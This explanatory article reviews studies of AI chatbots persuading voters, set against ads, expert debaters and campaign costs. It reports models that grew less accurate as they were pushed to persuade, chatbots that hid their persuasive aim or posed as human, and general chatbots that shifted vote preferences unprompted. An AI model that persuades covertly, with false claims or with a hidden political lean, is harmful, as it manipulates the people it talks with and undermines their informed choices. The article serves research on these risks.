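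According to Vargiu and Nai, the models that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also made the most errors. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 50 per cent more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every technique they had found to help could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. This combination also made the AI less accurate.

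David Rand, who worked on both studies, rejects the idea that the errors made the AI persuasive, telling Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A simpler explanation is that an AI pushed to produce more and more claims runs out of accurate ones and starts using inaccurate ones. Making more claims would then increase both persuasion and error, without the errors adding to the persuasion.

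The election experiments fit this explanation. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports no association between how accurate a conversation was and how much it persuaded. AIs arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those arguing for their rivals, but no more persuasive. In the United States, conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character.

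The researchers didn't directly test whether false claims persuade better than true ones, because they didn't randomly assign people to hear one or the other. A referee suggested doing this, but the researchers left it for later work. For now there is no good evidence that false claims persuade better. There is also little sign that they persuade worse, which suggests that participants often couldn't tell the difference.

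## Comparison with advertising and real campaigns

In the abstract of their Nature article, Lin and colleagues say the conversations had larger effects than those typically seen from video advertisements. Whether the effects are larger, and by how much, depends a good deal on which numbers are compared.

### The advertising benchmark

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential race on about 34,000 people. On average, seeing a political ad instead of an unrelated one moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero.

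That 0.7 can't be compared directly with the American gap in vote choice of 2 to 3 percentage points, because the comparison groups differ. The ad experiments compared people who saw one side's message with people who saw nothing political. The American gap is between people whose AI argued for one candidate and people whose AI argued for the other, so it combines two effects in opposite directions. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that a conversation is three or four times as persuasive as an ad.

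The closest comparison with ads is the change in voters' choices from before to after a conversation with one AI. Lin and colleagues report that the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who talked with the pro-Trump AI. These changes are two to three times the effect of the average ad. Even this comparison is rough, because the candidate experiments had no neutral control group and the confidence interval for the pro-Trump AI (0.6 to 2.3 points) includes the ad figure.

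AI's advantage over advertising nearly disappears on the attitude scales. The advertising effect of 0.05 on a five-point scale is a little over 1 per cent of the scale's length, and each AI in the American experiment moved preferences by a little under 1.5 per cent of its scale's length. The comparison is inexact because one scale measures liking for a single candidate and the other measures a contrast between two, but a large difference is unlikely.

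In Canada, the share choosing Carney rose by about 5 percentage points after conversations with the AI that argued for him, and the share choosing Poilievre rose by about 7 after the standard conversations with the AI that argued for him. These effects look much bigger than 0.7, but that figure comes from ads about two of the most famous people in America. A fair benchmark would be Canadian ads for the same two leaders, tested on similar voters.

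The average ad may also be the wrong comparison, since campaigns can test their ads before paying to air them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments, covering 617 ads, that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. A campaign that tests a dozen ads and airs the best one should persuade more voters than it would with an average ad.

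Field experiments, which study real campaigns contacting real voters, find even smaller effects. Across 49 of them, the best estimate of the average persuasive effect in a US general election is zero. Lin and colleagues tested their AI only on survey participants, so comparing the two sets of results directly would be biased against ads.

The researchers accept much of this. During peer review, they added a statement to the article that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional ads, particularly in the United States (*Peer Review File*, 2025). The American conversations also lasted about eight minutes each, while a typical ad lasts 30 or 60 seconds.

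### Chatbots and ads in the same experiment

In a better test, people from the same pool are randomly assigned to a chatbot or an ad and answer the same questions. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report two such experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*. The experiments had 10,417 participants in total and concerned policies rather than candidates.

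In the first study, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points.

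The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The ads took a fraction of the time of a conversation, but they did as well as the chatbot at raising the share of people who agreed, and slightly better on the full five-point scale.

Newer models did better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four models on 12,988 people in August 2025, again measuring support for policies. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and an ad raised it by 5.9.

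The minimum-wage comparison is weaker than it looks because a technical fault made the ad show up as a blank page. The researchers instead took the ad's effect from their earlier study (9.7 before adjustment) and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. They ran a second experiment that November with GPT-5, Gemini 3 and other recent models, but left out the human advocate. The claim that chatbots now beat ads is therefore based mostly on one immigration video.

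It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. In the first experiment of the 2026 paper, the chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as the earlier chatbots. The earlier chatbots also had detailed advice based on door-to-door canvassing, while the later ones had either no advice or an instruction to persuade with information.

Telling models to add more facts didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped some models slightly, but GPT-4.1 moved opinion by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Lin and colleagues' finding that facts persuade. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because telling a model to add more facts is a different test from forbidding it to use any. A model given no advice can still use facts, and in Poland the models did so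 by default.

### Expert human persuaders

Campaigns also persuade through people, such as canvassers and volunteers who text voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) had humans and AI models argue by text for positions on ten British policy issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

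The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the AI still moved agreement 4.1 points more than they did.

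The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI did only as well as the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, rather than from a rhetorical technique that people haven't learned.

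Few voters will read a 300-word reply to a text message, so a campaign's AI may have to be brief. If so, it may be no more persuasive than a very good human persuader, though it would be far cheaper and could talk to many voters at once.

In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. However, the canvassers were also working by text, which may not be how they persuade best.

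### Getting voters to talk

The participants in all of these experiments had already agreed to take part. A campaign would first have to find voters who are willing to talk with a chatbot, whereas an ad can play before a video that someone wanted to watch.

In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of persuading voters through AI conversations. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, first unpaid and then for a dollar. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a survey platform, and, for comparison, the cost of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

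| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat through Meta ad, unpaid | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat through Meta ad, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the assumptions in the third column. In the first experiment, the video ad and the chatbot both had a lasting effect of about 5 points. The researchers assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would carry over to the real world, but only 1 per cent of the ad's effect would.

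The 1 per cent figure was the lowest answer Chen and colleagues got when they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well survey results for ads carry over to real life. At the median answer, 14 per cent, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, since Prolific participants engaged with it more willingly than people who came through Meta.

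"Persuaded voter" is also a generous term, because the 5 points refer to support for a tuition policy. In the Harris–Trump experiment, each AI shifted vote choice by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. At the same prices per conversation, each changed voting intention would cost roughly $110 to $260, assuming none of the effect fades.

Reaching enough voters is a bigger problem than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta invitation, 73, or less than 1 per cent, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If a campaign showed the invitation to 5 million voters in one state and got the same response, about 44,000 would talk to the chatbot. Based on the American effects on vote choice, the campaign would gain roughly 600 to 950 votes, and based on the Canadian effects, perhaps 2,200 to 3,200. That could decide a very close race, but most statewide races aren't that close.

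Even this may be optimistic, because the people who choose to talk to a chatbot won't be a random sample. Opposing voters moved most on the preference scale, but they are presumably the least likely to accept an invitation from the other side's chatbot. Lin and colleagues call this a major obstacle to using the method in real campaigns.

### What participants knew about the AI's aims

A voter who talks with a campaign's chatbot will usually know its aim. Accounts differ on whether the participants in these experiments knew the AI's aim. Nature Asia's press summary says they did, but according to the supplementary methods, the researchers described the AI as neutral, told participants the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and revealed the aim only afterwards.

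The supplementary methods are the better source, because they come from the people who ran the experiment and describe what participants were told on screen. The Canadian experiment used a similar procedure, and the researchers' list of changes doesn't include a warning about persuasion. Participants did know they were talking with an AI, and whoever wrote the press summary may have confused this with knowing the AI's purpose. Many participants probably worked out the purpose anyway once the AI had spent three rounds praising the same candidate.

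The results are a better guide to covert persuasion than to an official campaign chatbot, because participants believed the AI was neutral. They may have trusted it more than they would trust a chatbot with a campaign's name on it, so the experiments may overstate what an openly partisan chatbot can do. If participants had known the AI's aim from the start, they might have been on their guard, and the experiments would then have understated what a chatbot with a hidden aim can do.

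The size of the bias is unclear. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive in both cases. But people may react differently when they learn that a chatbot works for a candidate they dislike.

### Rival chatbots and other messages

If one campaign can use a persuasive chatbot, so can its opponent. In the American experiment the two AIs were about equally persuasive, so if both reached the same number of similar voters, their effects would roughly cancel out. The advantage would go to whichever side got more people to talk to its chatbot, or reached more persuadable voters in competitive states.

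No participant in the candidate experiments talked with both AIs, so the results don't show what happens when a voter hears both cases one after the other. The second conversation might undo the effect of the first, or it might have less effect than usual because the voter has already heard the obvious replies to its arguments.

After the American experiment, participants went back to a real campaign, with its ads, news and arguments with relatives. The estimate that about a third of the effect lasted a month therefore already reflects some competing messages. The experiment didn't test what would happen if an opposing campaign knew which voters had talked with a chatbot and contacted them afterwards.

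### From survey answers to action

All three election experiments measured only what people said. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also change what people do. In the study, AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

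The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8p more to the organisation behind the petition. So AI can get people to act, at least when the action is quick and they can take it straight after the conversation.

More surprisingly, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Telling the AI to focus on information about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures.

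This evidence is weaker than it seems. Eight or 15 conditions are very few for estimating a correlation, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. The correlations are also across versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they don't show that someone whose opinion has changed will fail to act on it.

The petition results are probably better evidence about turnout than about vote choice. Signing a petition takes extra effort, as does going to vote, but someone who already plans to vote can pick a different candidate with no extra effort. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause and the behaviour of people who did. The Harris–Trump experiment showed a similar split between candidate preference and likelihood of voting.

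### Text messages and chatbot advice in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first national US elections after Nature published the results. Text messaging was an obvious way for campaigns to use this kind of AI, because they already send billions of texts each election cycle and their volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters on texting platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their paper on expert persuaders that campaigns are reportedly now using AI for such conversations.

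Campaigns can reach people cheaply by text, but the voter still has to reply. A campaign's use of a method is poor evidence that it works, since campaigns have long spent money on mail and phone calls that persuade very few people in general elections.

The recruitment problem doesn't arise when voters ask a general chatbot for advice, because they start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use such chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. These chatbots aren't instructed to support a candidate, but they could still influence how people vote.

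In the 2024 paper *Hidden Persuaders*, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three AI models over five exchanges. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Each person who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The whole 3.9-point change could therefore come from about 2 per cent of participants switching from Trump to Biden. That figure is close to the 2.1-point rise in Harris's share among people who talked with an AI that was trying to win them over. The samples and conversations were too different for an exact comparison, and newer models may lean less, or in another direction. But if a widely used chatbot does lean towards one side, a rival campaign can't easily cancel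 the effect by launching its own, because it would have to persuade voters to use it.
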